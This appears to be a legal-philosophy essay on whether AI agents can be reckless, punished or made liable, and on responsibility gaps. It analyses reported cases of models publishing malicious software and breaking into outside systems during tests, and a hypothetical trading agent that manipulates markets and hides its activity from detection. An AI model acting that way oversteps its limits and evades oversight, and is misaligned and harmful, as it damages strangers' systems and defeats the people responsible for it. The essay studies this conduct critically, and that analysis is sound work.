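Mythos 5 published malicious software during a test, which is the clearest real case for applying the four levels. Suppose that harming strangers' computers is a crime and that a court could try the model for it.

The model's persistence suggests that its purpose, in the functional sense, was to publish the software. Its purpose was probably not to harm real strangers. It would have had the same reason to publish if nobody outside the exercise had installed the software, so the harm to those who did was a side effect.

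Knowledge depends on whether the model was aware that the systems were real. Anthropic first suggested that the model believed they were not. That would have been a good defence, because under the Code a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the mental state that the crime requires. Although Anthropic withdrew that explanation, the evidence of knowledge is still weak. The model's estimates of the risk were low, and the separate copies that recognised the evidence as real show only that the model could have known.

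Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that its target was real but hardly considered whether it had permission. A prosecutor could therefore probably prove that it knew the target was real, but not that it knew it lacked permission.

Negligence is the easiest level to establish because it does not require awareness. Most people looking for money to pay for a phone number would have wondered whether they were still in an exercise. Anthropic itself calls the model's assessment of its situation negligent.

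A reasonable human being may not be the right standard. Ashton raises the alternative of a "reasonable algorithm", and mentions Ryan Abbott's argument that if one standard applied to both self-driving cars and people, it would eventually demand more care than any human driver could manage as the cars improved. For Mythos 5, the separate copies provide a standard that does not involve people, and the original run fell well below it. But negligence is not enough for most serious crimes, so it matters a great deal whether recklessness can be found.

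### Was it reckless?

Recklessness is defined partly by the risk itself, which must be substantial and unjustifiable. The worse a harm would be, the less likely it has to be for the risk to count as substantial. Ashton contrasts a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window with the same chance of killing someone. He adds that small risks accumulate when a machine repeats an action. If each of 200 runs has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a harm, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Attacking strangers to pass a test is also clearly unjustifiable, so a court could find a substantial and unjustifiable risk without knowing anything about the model's mind.

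The rest of the definition requires the model to have consciously disregarded that risk. The reruns fit this well, since stronger signs of a real target changed Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. Anthropic also found five places in the original transcript where the model responded to signs of a real system by reasoning that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. None of these came while it was considering a harmful action, so they are weaker evidence of conscious disregard than they seem.

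Timing also matters, because criminal law normally requires the guilty mind to coincide with the act. The model had almost stopped admitting possible harm by the time it published the software, so the case for recklessness is stronger at the point when it began carrying out the plan than at publication. Even the early admissions are imperfect evidence, because asking a model whether it might be hurting someone can prompt a thought it did not have before.

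Suppose a court nevertheless accepted that Mythos 5 had represented the risk, could use that information in its reasoning, and carried on. The model was reckless if functional awareness is enough, but nobody can show that it was reckless if the law requires felt awareness.

A good legal argument supports accepting functional awareness. The word "consciously" in the Code distinguishes a driver who sees a red light and ignores it from one who fails to see it. Jurors do not have to decide what seeing the light felt like. Gardner's reason for requiring a guilty mind is that law works by guiding people, and this also seems to require only a state that can guide conduct.

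This could make recklessness too easy to find. A lift controller might calculate a 10 per cent chance that its brake will slip and carry on because its engineers set the limit at 15 per cent, but nobody would call it reckless. A sensible functional definition would therefore require that the system can not only calculate a risk but also weigh it against its goal and stop because of it. Mythos 5 may have had some of this ability, although the reruns in which it dropped its original plan do not settle whether it did.

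Someone who shares Véliz's view could accept all of this and still call Mythos 5 dangerous rather than reckless, because recklessness is a degree of fault and, on her view, a system that feels nothing cannot be at fault. A legislature could define awareness functionally for AI systems and let courts find recklessness on that basis, but such a finding would not show that the system deserved punishment.

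## Could an AI system itself be punished or made liable?

If a court found an AI agent reckless, it would have to decide how to respond. Human offenders usually face punishment, which has five traditional purposes: to give offenders what they deserve, to deter them and others, to make them unable to offend again (incapacitation), to reform them, and to condemn publicly what they did. Some of these purposes depend far more than others on the offender's inner states.

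### What punishment is for

Desert is the justification for punishment that depends most on inner states. Offenders deserve punishment only if they are to blame, and the punishment has to be bad for them. Nobody can show that the contest agent is to blame for breaking into the dentist's computer. Nobody knows what would be bad for it either, since being switched off may be no worse for it than finishing a task.

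Desert can also limit punishment. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, attribute to Hart the view that courts may punish people to prevent crime, but never more than they deserve. This stops a court from hurting one person just to frighten others. The limit protects the interests of whoever is punished, so a sanction without blame would wrong an AI agent only if the agent had interests, for example because it could suffer.

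Incapacitation does not require inner states. The software firm can cut off the agent's internet access to prevent harm, just as an owner muzzles a dog. Reform does not require them either if it means only better behaviour, because engineers can train a model to leave strangers' computers alone without knowing whether it understands why it should. But reform can also mean coming to see that one was wrong, as a reformed burglar does, and this requires moral competence. Because of the mimicry problem, a retrained model's apology would be poor evidence of such competence.

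Public condemnation is addressed partly to the offender, who has to understand it, and partly to everyone else. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." He was later arrested with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged Chail like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. A court could tell the public that such encouragement is wrong without knowing anything about the chatbot's mind, but it could do this just as well when sentencing Chail or judging the company behind the app. Convicting the chatbot would add only the claim that a chatbot can be guilty, which may be false.

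This leaves deterrence, which seems to require that the offender can anticipate a sanction and change its plans. Those are functional states, so deterrence has become the main argument for sanctioning machines.

### Convicting a machine

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposes three ways of dealing with a crime that involves an AI system. If someone uses the system to commit the crime, the law can treat the system as an innocent instrument and convict that person, as it would convict a man who sends a small child to steal. If nobody planned the crime but it was a natural and probable consequence of what the programmer or user did, the law can convict the programmer or user. Under the third and most controversial model, direct liability, the law can convict the system itself.

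Hallevy argues that an AI system can be directly liable because a crime consists of certain external and mental elements, and anything that satisfies all of them can be guilty of it. Companies are already criminally liable although they are not human, and he sees no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI system.

A list of elements leaves out capacity. A six-year-old who takes a neighbour's bicycle, meaning to keep it, may satisfy every element of theft, but she is too young to be guilty. Likewise, showing that the contest agent knowingly entered the dentist's computer would not settle whether it could be guilty of anything. The comparison with companies is also weaker than Hallevy suggests. A fine on a company works because its directors and shareholders dislike losing money, but an AI system has no directors.

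In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) take the idea of punishing AI seriously but reject it. One of their examples is Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online marketplace. In 2015 it bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. They later returned everything except the ecstasy. There were people to question in that case, but Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call hard AI crimes, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a human did it and no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

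They think the usual objection, that a machine cannot have a guilty mind, is not decisive. A court could attribute to the machine the mental states of people connected with it, as courts do with companies. The court could instead apply strict liability or develop a functional test of the machine's own intentions. Convicting AI systems might also deter some harm and reassure victims that the law takes their injuries seriously.

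Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that the drawbacks are too great. Convictions could confuse people about what guilt means, and the penalties could harm innocent owners and users. Punishing machines could also lead to what they call "rights creep", because once the law treats machines as fit for punishment, lawyers may argue that machines should also have a defendant's rights. They would rather make modest changes to the criminal law for people and expand civil liability, which they think would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

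That judgment depends partly on how common hard AI crimes are, and AI agents do far more on their own now than in 2019. But the argument has held up fairly well. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026, everyone knew which company had built them and set up the tests. Convicting Mythos 5 of a crime would have added little to what Anthropic could do by retraining it.

### Deterrence without blame

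Nerantzi and Sartor agree that AI agents lack the moral competence that criminal law requires, but they think the debate about blame has distracted people from a practical problem. If no human is at fault and the only remedy is compensation, a crime that earns more than it costs will still be worth committing. They propose a separate system of sanctions for machines, intended only to deter. Courts would still judge the people involved under ordinary criminal law.

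Nerantzi and Sartor take the idea from economists such as Gary Becker, who described criminals as people who break the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. This description is often wrong about people, because they act on impulse and know little about sentencing. It can also be criticised morally for treating offenders as mere means to lower crime rates. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that neither objection applies to a machine that engineers designed to maximise a numerical goal and that has no moral rights.

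Their example is a trading program whose only goal is profit. Honest trading is worth 2 points to it. Manipulating the market is worth 10 points if nobody notices and 8 if somebody does, because of the damage to its reputation. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the expected value of manipulation is (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 10) = 9.6 points, so the program manipulates the market. If the law adds a penalty of 100 points for detected manipulation, the expected value falls to (0.2 × −92) + (0.8 × 10) = −10.4 points, and the program trades honestly.

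Nerantzi and Sartor want the penalty to exceed both the program's gain and the victims' loss, because the aim is to stop the manipulation, not just to charge for it. They also want an upper limit, because courts will sometimes blame the wrong program and because a program should occasionally do what would normally be a crime, for instance in an emergency.

This calculation does not require the program to feel anything. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that even bacteria change direction when the mixture of nutrients and toxins around them changes. They have also built an online simulation that shows language models responding as legal penalties rise and fall. A system can therefore respond to incentives without being conscious, but this does not show that legal sanctions would influence the AI agents that people actually use.

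### What would have to enter the agent's planning?

A sanction can deter an agent only if the agent expects it before acting, connects it with the act, and treats it as an obstacle to its goal. Suppose the software firm told the contest agent to win by morning. A £50,000 fine on the firm next year would matter to the agent only if its goal included protecting the firm's money. Even a threat to delete the agent afterwards might not deter it, because it would already have won. It might respond to a rule that disqualifies any entrant who uses a stranger's computer, but only if it knew about the rule before it guessed the password.

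An agent with frozen weights would not learn from being punished afterwards unless someone added a record of the punishment to its memory. Engineers could train the next version to avoid break-ins, and that might work well, but the new version would avoid them because of its training, not because it feared a penalty.

The trading example also shows how easily deterrence can fail, because the penalty gives the program a reason to hide what it does. If the program finds a way to cut the chance of detection from 20 to 5 per cent, manipulation is worth (0.05 × −92) + (0.95 × 10) = 4.9 points, which again beats honest trading.

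An agent can also discount a penalty because it thinks the situation is not real. Suppose the trading program is 98 per cent sure it is in a test, where its profits count towards its score but nobody will impose the penalty. The expected penalty falls from 20 points (0.2 × 100) to 0.4 points (0.02 × 20), so the program manipulates the market. Mythos 5 usually treated its surroundings as simulated, so a penalty that applied only in the real world might have had very little effect on it.

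Anthropic's reruns give mixed evidence about whether models respond to incentives. One model reliably gave up once it could do so without penalty, but signs that the target was real barely changed Mythos 5's behavior. Language models have no explicit table of payoffs that a legislature could change, so someone has to put the penalty into their instructions or training, and it may have less influence hundreds of steps later.

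That someone will usually be the developer or the firm using the agent. Nerantzi and Sartor accept this and suggest requiring people who deploy such agents to give them a mechanism that takes sanctions into account. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project goes further, proposing that courts punish only humans who leave out the mechanism or delegate carelessly. The plan to deter machines therefore becomes largely a safety rule for the people who build and use them.

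If developers can build in a penalty, they might as well build in a prohibition. Nerantzi and Sartor use the term *machina legalis* for a program that treats obeying the law as an overriding constraint. They concede that such a program is feasible, but prefer penalties because one mechanism can then handle both crimes and civil wrongs. American law, for example, often allows a party to break a contract and pay damages when that is more efficient than keeping it, and a program that treated every legal duty as absolute could not do this. A prohibition seems simpler and safer for market manipulation or breaking into computers, which nobody wants even if the offender pays damages. Nerantzi and Sartor also describe a mixed design that forbids the most serious crimes outright and attaches high penalties to lesser ones.

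### The problem of copies

Even a well-designed sanction has to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who uses an AI agent to speed up his internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and queries models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, the others all produce denials, and nobody can tell which one made the decision to use that network.

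They explain the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does so that Betty can carry on, and only punishing both will deter them. Deterring an AI system would likewise require knowing which copies share a goal and would count a loss to one as a loss to all. A copy that wants to finish its own task has no reason to care what happens to another copy, but if every copy wants the same thing, shutting one down may not matter to any of them.

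In the contest case, a court could try to sanction the running copy, the model or the company. The copy that broke in stopped running when the contest ended, so there may be nothing left to sanction. The court could order the developer to withdraw the model, but this would also stop thousands of copies that were doing unrelated work, such as translating letters and checking invoices. The court could fine the company under existing rules, and the penalty would fall on people.

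Sanctioning copies of an AI system that did nothing seems unfair, but the strength of this objection depends on the sanction's purpose. The objection is strong if the purpose is punishment, because criminal law punishes people for what they did, not for what they would have done in someone else's place. The innocent copies would be wronged only if they have interests, but their users would lose a service through no fault of their own.

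If the purpose is safety, the objection is much weaker. All copies of a model have the same weights, so what one did is evidence of what the others might do in the same situation. For example, the Anthropic model that stopped after recognising a real company rarely stopped in reruns, and it would make little sense to praise the copy that stopped and condemn the rest. A car recall is justified even though it includes cars whose brakes have not failed yet, and withdrawing a model can be justified in the same way, without calling it a punishment.

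### Legal persons without minds

Civil liability raises fewer of these difficulties, because the dentist wants compensation more than she wants anyone to suffer. An AI system could owe her money if it were a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and the law does not require them to be conscious. They can own buildings, sign contracts and pay damages, although they cannot vote.

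Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart. They would ask which parts of the bundle would be useful in a particular case, rather than whether an AI system is really a person. A system might be open to sanctions without having the right to vote, much as a tenant can farm a field that only the landlord can sell.

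Leibo and colleagues mention two existing cases in which the law treats a thing as a person or a defendant. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in recognition of its place in the lives of the local Māori people. Under maritime law, a claimant who cannot reach a ship's foreign owner can sue the ship, and a court can have it seized and sold to pay the debt. They suggest that courts could treat some AI agents like ships. Suppose a program earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victim has nobody to sue, but a court could seize the program's money or "arrest" its software.

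Seizing money would be more effective than seizing the software. Arresting a ship works because the ship is in only one place and its owner wants it back. A program may have copies in several countries, so seizing one might not inconvenience anybody.

Leibo and colleagues argue that a community can assign liability and culpability without settling whether a system is conscious. This is persuasive for liability, which a legislature can create, but less persuasive for culpability. A community could call the contest agent culpable, but on Gardner's view this might be only a legal fiction, and the dentist could still reasonably ask whether the agent really was culpable.

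### Where the money would come from

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, run by AI systems but owned by humans. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) adds that the owners would have to disclose who they are. The A-corp would hold its own money and computing power. A digital certificate would show which actions were officially its own, so a victim could trace a contract or payment to the A-corp and then to its owners.

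This is also meant to solve the problem of copies. An AI system needs computing power to pursue any goal. The systems managing an A-corp would therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since a badly chosen partner could waste the A-corp's resources or get it sued. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Over time, the surviving ones should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and the threat of losing money would influence them.

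The proposal is ingenious, but it relies on competition to produce agents coherent enough to respond to the law, and AI agents could do a lot of damage before that happened. It would also give AI systems control of property so that it could be taken away from them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no firm position on AI personhood but notes the danger that AI systems could use personhood to accumulate resources and power.

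A simpler worry is that an AI entity would shield the people behind it from liability. Suppose the software firm puts its agent into a separate company with £50,000, and the agent causes £3 million of damage. If the victims can claim only from that company, they will lose £2.95 million, while the firm keeps the profits from the contests that went well. Arbel and colleagues would still allow claims against human owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, but victims would still bear losses if the A-corp had too little money and nobody was at fault.

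Compulsory insurance would be a better answer. Suppose one agent in a thousand causes a £3 million loss each year. An insurer would have to charge about £3,000 a year per agent, plus its own costs, and more for a model with a bad record. It would not need to know whether any of the agents meant to do harm. But an insurer could cover the firm on the same terms, so making the AI system a separate legal person adds little. Doing so is most useful when there is no owner to insure, as with the program that keeps running after its creator dies.

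### Duties without personhood

An AI system could also have legal duties without being a legal person. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when their users tell them not to. They worry about agents that, like loyal henchmen, would do anything for their employer except betray him. Human officials may refuse or report an illegal order, and a government that replaced them with obedient machines would lose that safeguard.

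Under this proposal, AI agents would be legal actors, with duties under the law but not necessarily the rights of legal persons. The state could require developers or users to show that an agent follows the law before they deploy it in a sensitive role, such as government work, and would not rely mainly on punishing agents. If the contest agent were law-following, it would treat the ban on entering other people's computers as a reason to stop, whatever the firm had told it about winning.

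The Institute for Law & AI gives another reason for imposing duties on AI systems directly. Employers are normally liable for civil wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent with no legal duties cannot commit such a wrong, so it is hard to apply this rule to its employer. Courts could ask whether a human would have been at fault for the same act, but the Institute thinks it would be better to reason about AI systems in their own right, because they differ so much from people. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly argues that the law can attach consequences to artificial agency without granting personhood or moral standing.

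This is the most promising of the proposals, because it requires reliable behaviour, which investigators can test, rather than guilt. Inner states would still matter to some extent, since some duties, such as the ban on spoofing, would need a functional definition of intent. The agent would also have to handle exceptions, such as breaking a speed limit to get someone to hospital.

Reliability is the larger obstacle. Mythos 5 became much less likely to follow a reminder about outside systems after only a few turns of its own work, and an agent that obeys the law only just after a reminder is not law-following in any useful sense.

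### What lawmakers have decided

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Electronic personhood never became law, and in October 2020 the Parliament said in a resolution on civil liability that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

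Several American states have banned legal personhood for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or both. At least four states have passed such bills: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records the bill as complete on 28 April 2026.

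Other bills have not got as far. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Ohio's H.B. 469 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, running a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). It was still in a House committee in April 2026. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

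Some sponsors have religious reasons, but many want to stop companies from blaming their software. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the Ohio bill as an attempt to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence. These bans would prevent a firm from moving its liability to an electronic person with no assets. They would not make it easier for the dentist to prove that the firm was careless. The law can also already hold several parties responsible for one loss.

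Declaring that AI systems are not conscious is harder to justify than denying them personhood, because a legislature can't settle a scientific question by vote. It can decide who may own property or be liable for debts without any finding about consciousness, as it does for companies. The Regulatory Review recommends that such laws expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless legislators renew them. It also reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court as a violation of the separation of powers.

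The wording of the bans will matter if legislators later want AI systems to have duties of their own. A law like Utah's denies them personhood, but may leave room for duties that do not depend on it. Ohio's bill would also prevent them from bearing liability, so a court probably could not take money from an AI entity, however much it had. Argentina may go in the opposite direction. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Javier Milei offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" with optional human shareholders. If such a corporation had no human owner, its victims might be able to claim only the money it held.

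## If no human intended the harm, is anyone to blame?

Laws that deny AI systems personhood leave liability with people and companies, but they do not show that any of those people did wrong. Nobody at the software firm or the developer wanted the contest agent to break into the dentist's computer. If it makes no sense to blame the agent either, no one is to blame for what happened to her, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

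### The argument for a gap

Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary products. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because buyers don't expect that. Whoever had control is responsible, and people can control a product only if they know how it will behave.

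Machines that learn make it harder to blame the manufacturer for harm. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. The failure isn't an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors.

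Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers trying the programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft, and finds none of these satisfactory. Together, Matthias and Sparrow give roughly the following argument:

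1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers of a sufficiently autonomous machine cannot do this.
3. The people who deploy it cannot do this either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible. (Sparrow's reason is that punishment requires suffering, and he doubts that a machine will ever suffer in the way we do.)
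5. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias thinks we cannot do without learning machines, so we will have to find a moral and legal way to deal with the responsibility gap they create. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because someone must be able to answer for each death in a war.

He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for a commander to control them but are too young to be responsible. The comparison is apt, but it suggests an answer to his argument, because most of us would blame a commander for giving a child a rifle even if the commander could not predict whom the child would shoot.

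### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. They call his the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong. When a self-driving car crashes, the driver, the manufacturer, several software companies and a regulator may each have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies had this problem long before machines could learn. AI makes it worse by adding parties and making the system's behaviour harder to explain.

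In the moral accountability gap, people can't explain to one another what they did and why. Despite its name, this gap is mainly about answerability. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient why the software diagnosed cancer. The public accountability gap is the same problem between officials and citizens. Some American states hired private contractors to build systems for allocating welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

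The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system don't realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a manager might believe that her product's effect on people's privacy is not her concern.

In the contest case, the dentist might learn who was careless and still get no explanation of why the agent chose her computer. The active gap is the most useful to think about, because people can still do something about it. Someone at the firm should have asked what the agent could reach overnight. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole system of people and machines so that it follows the relevant human reasons and suits what the people in it can do. For the firm, this might mean a list of permitted computers and an employee who can understand an alert and stop the agent.

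### The desire to punish someone

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes another gap, between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. He cites experiments in which people punish according to how blameworthy the offender is, even when they say they favour deterrence. As robots cause more harm, victims will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. Danaher argues that they will often find nobody, because the robots lack the necessary mental capacities and their makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it.

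Any remaining blame may also be divided among many people. If 200 engineers each made a small mistake, it may be that none deserves more than mild criticism, even if the mistakes together caused a death. Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill, for instance with strict liability or insurance, but neither provides victims with someone who deserves punishment.

Danaher accepts the objection that leaving a harm unpunished is no injustice if nobody deserves punishment, but he worries that frustrated people may punish a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Danaher also thinks reformers could use cases where nobody deserves punishment to argue for a less retributive criminal law.

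### Blaming the decision to release it

The most common reply to the second and third premises is that we can blame people for an earlier decision. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day can't predict which barn will catch fire, but he is to blame if one does, because he knew the fire might spread. Likewise, the developer could not have predicted that the agent would choose this dentist. But the agent's weights were frozen, so the developer could have run it thousands of times before release and measured how often it broke into anything.

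Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind in a footnote. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible. This is the weakest step in his argument, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, not of exactly what will go wrong.

The reply has limits. Danaher says it would be unfair to treat every release of an autonomous machine as reckless, since we don't treat other useful inventions that way. If a developer tested its agent thoroughly and blocked its access to outside computers, but was unlucky, we have little to blame the developer for. And a careless developer is to blame only for carelessness, so some of the blame that a human burglar would deserve goes to nobody.

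Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give a mathematical version of the reply. In their example, 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and two factories have 20 kilograms each. Factory A decides whether to dump its pollutant, then factory B decides after seeing what A did. They call a factory responsible for the dead fish if it could have guaranteed the fish's survival. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. If A dumps, B can no longer save the fish, but A could not have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped anyway. Neither factory is then responsible, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

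However, A is responsible for the gap, because if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any dead fish. Jiang and Naumov call responsibility for a gap second-order responsibility. With more parties, there can also be a gap in second-order responsibility, and someone may be responsible for that gap. They prove that if a fixed number of parties decide one after another, each acting once, someone is always responsible at some level.

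This model is useful for thinking about the firm that gave its agent open internet access, since the firm may be responsible for an arrangement in which no human could prevent the harm. But the model leaves out whether anyone had reason to expect trouble, and an AI agent can count as one of the parties. The contest agent could have guaranteed that it did not delete the folder, so under the model it would be responsible and there would be no responsibility gap. But the dentist would still have nobody to blame if the agent cannot deserve blame.

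A theorem published in 2026 seems to point the other way. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals:

- Nobody is responsible for an outcome they did not help to cause.
- Nobody's share exceeds what they could have foreseen.
- At least one party has a share that is more than trivial.
- The shares account for the whole outcome.

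In the model, these conditions provably conflict once the AI agents are autonomous enough, if people and agents also influence each other in a loop. As a rough example, if four parties could each foresee the outcome only well enough to bear 20 per cent of the responsibility, nobody bears the remaining 20 per cent.

The condition that the shares must account for the whole outcome is doubtful for blame. Several people can each be fully to blame for the same wrong, and a lone driver can be only slightly to blame for a terrible accident. The condition makes more sense for damages, because a court has to divide a fixed sum. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that groups could share accountability above the threshold, and they mention the existing rule that courts can hold several defendants jointly liable.

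### Tolerating gaps or denying them

Other philosophers accept some gaps but deny that they matter much. Matthias himself mentions a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar point about bridges, which sometimes collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller think we can accept this if the builders made the risk as low as was technically feasible and did not expose anyone to an unfair share of it. They would treat AI the same way.

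Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that we know roughly what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but people disagree about what they are for AI. This is a fair objection to the bridge comparison today, but it may not last, since engineers had to work out their standards for bridges too.

Peter Königs also asks whether the gaps are a real problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga place him among those who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Tigard (2020) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and denies that technology creates a gap at all. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of technology. His view is plausible if responsibility includes explaining, apologising and putting things right. It is less convincing for the severe blame that concerns Danaher, because a flexible practice could also lead us to blame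 those who don't deserve it.

Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that we should sometimes welcome a gap. If two patients need the last ventilator, the doctor might be relieved to have a machine choose between them. This argument does little to excuse the break-in, which was not a tragic choice, because the agent only had to win a contest and the dentist's records had nothing to do with it.

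### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The remaining replies reject the first premise, at least for some kinds of responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give victims someone to turn to, and a general who had accepted responsibility might think harder before using the weapon. But a person cannot become blameworthy by volunteering, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's crime doesn't become guilty of it.

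Trystan Goetze proposes a form of vicarious responsibility (responsibility for what someone or something else did) based on what he calls moral entanglement. We already accept something like this when parents apologise for a window their child has broken. Even if they supervised the child properly, it would be strange for them to say the matter had nothing to do with them.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people must answer for a harm, even if they are not at fault, provided that they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he called it bad luck and drove on. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it.

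To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from Gardner. If a father promises to take his children to the beach and can't, his reason for taking them remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver's duty to avoid hitting people remains after an accident, and the next best thing is to answer to the family.

When an AI system causes harm, many people may meet Kiener's two conditions, including the engineers who built the system, the staff who tested it and the people who used it. He therefore thinks the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. If he is right, the dentist can demand an answer from both the firm and the developer without first proving that either was careless, though in practice each may tell her to ask the other. It is less clear than in the driver's case that each engineer caused the loss, because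 the agent chose the steps that led to it. Kiener's view also leaves the culpability gap open, since people can owe an answer without deserving blame.

### If the developer had published a warning

Suppose the contest agent's developer had published a report six months earlier that the agent sometimes broke into other people's computers when it ran short of computing power, and that the software firm had access to the report but ignored it.

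Sparrow thinks that if makers disclose a limitation, responsibility for it passes to whoever deploys the system anyway. Matthias similarly allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift whose dangers it failed to advertise properly. Both are right about the firm, which can no longer claim ignorance. But the report also proves that the developer foresaw the behaviour. Publishing it was fair to the firm, which could have used the information, but did nothing for the dentist, who never saw it. Similarly, a breeder who sells a dog with a note saying that it bites has been honest with the buyer, but anyone the dog bites can still ask the breeder to justify the sale.

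The warning therefore strengthens the case for blaming the earlier decision, and it can apply to both companies. It weakens the comparison with bridges, which is most convincing when nobody could reasonably have prevented the accident. That comparison would still work if both companies had reduced the risk as far as they could and the agent's benefits justified the remaining risk, but a programming contest offers little benefit. The warning does not affect Kiener's view, which does not depend on whether anyone could foresee the harm. But the companies would owe a better answer than the lorry driver, who can say that he did his best. They would have to explain what they did about the warning.

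It also matters how specific a warning is. "The agent may behave unexpectedly" is too vague for a user to act on. It is much more useful to know that the agent broke in during 2 of 100 tests with internet access and in none without it. A firm with this information can prevent the harm, so it is fairer to blame the firm if it doesn't.

Since Anthropic published its accounts of four intrusions in 2026, it has been hard for any developer to claim that such a break-in was unforeseeable. Each published warning narrows the responsibility gap for the kind of behaviour it describes. A developer still has an excuse if nobody has seen that kind of harm before, or if it responded sensibly to a known risk and was unlucky.

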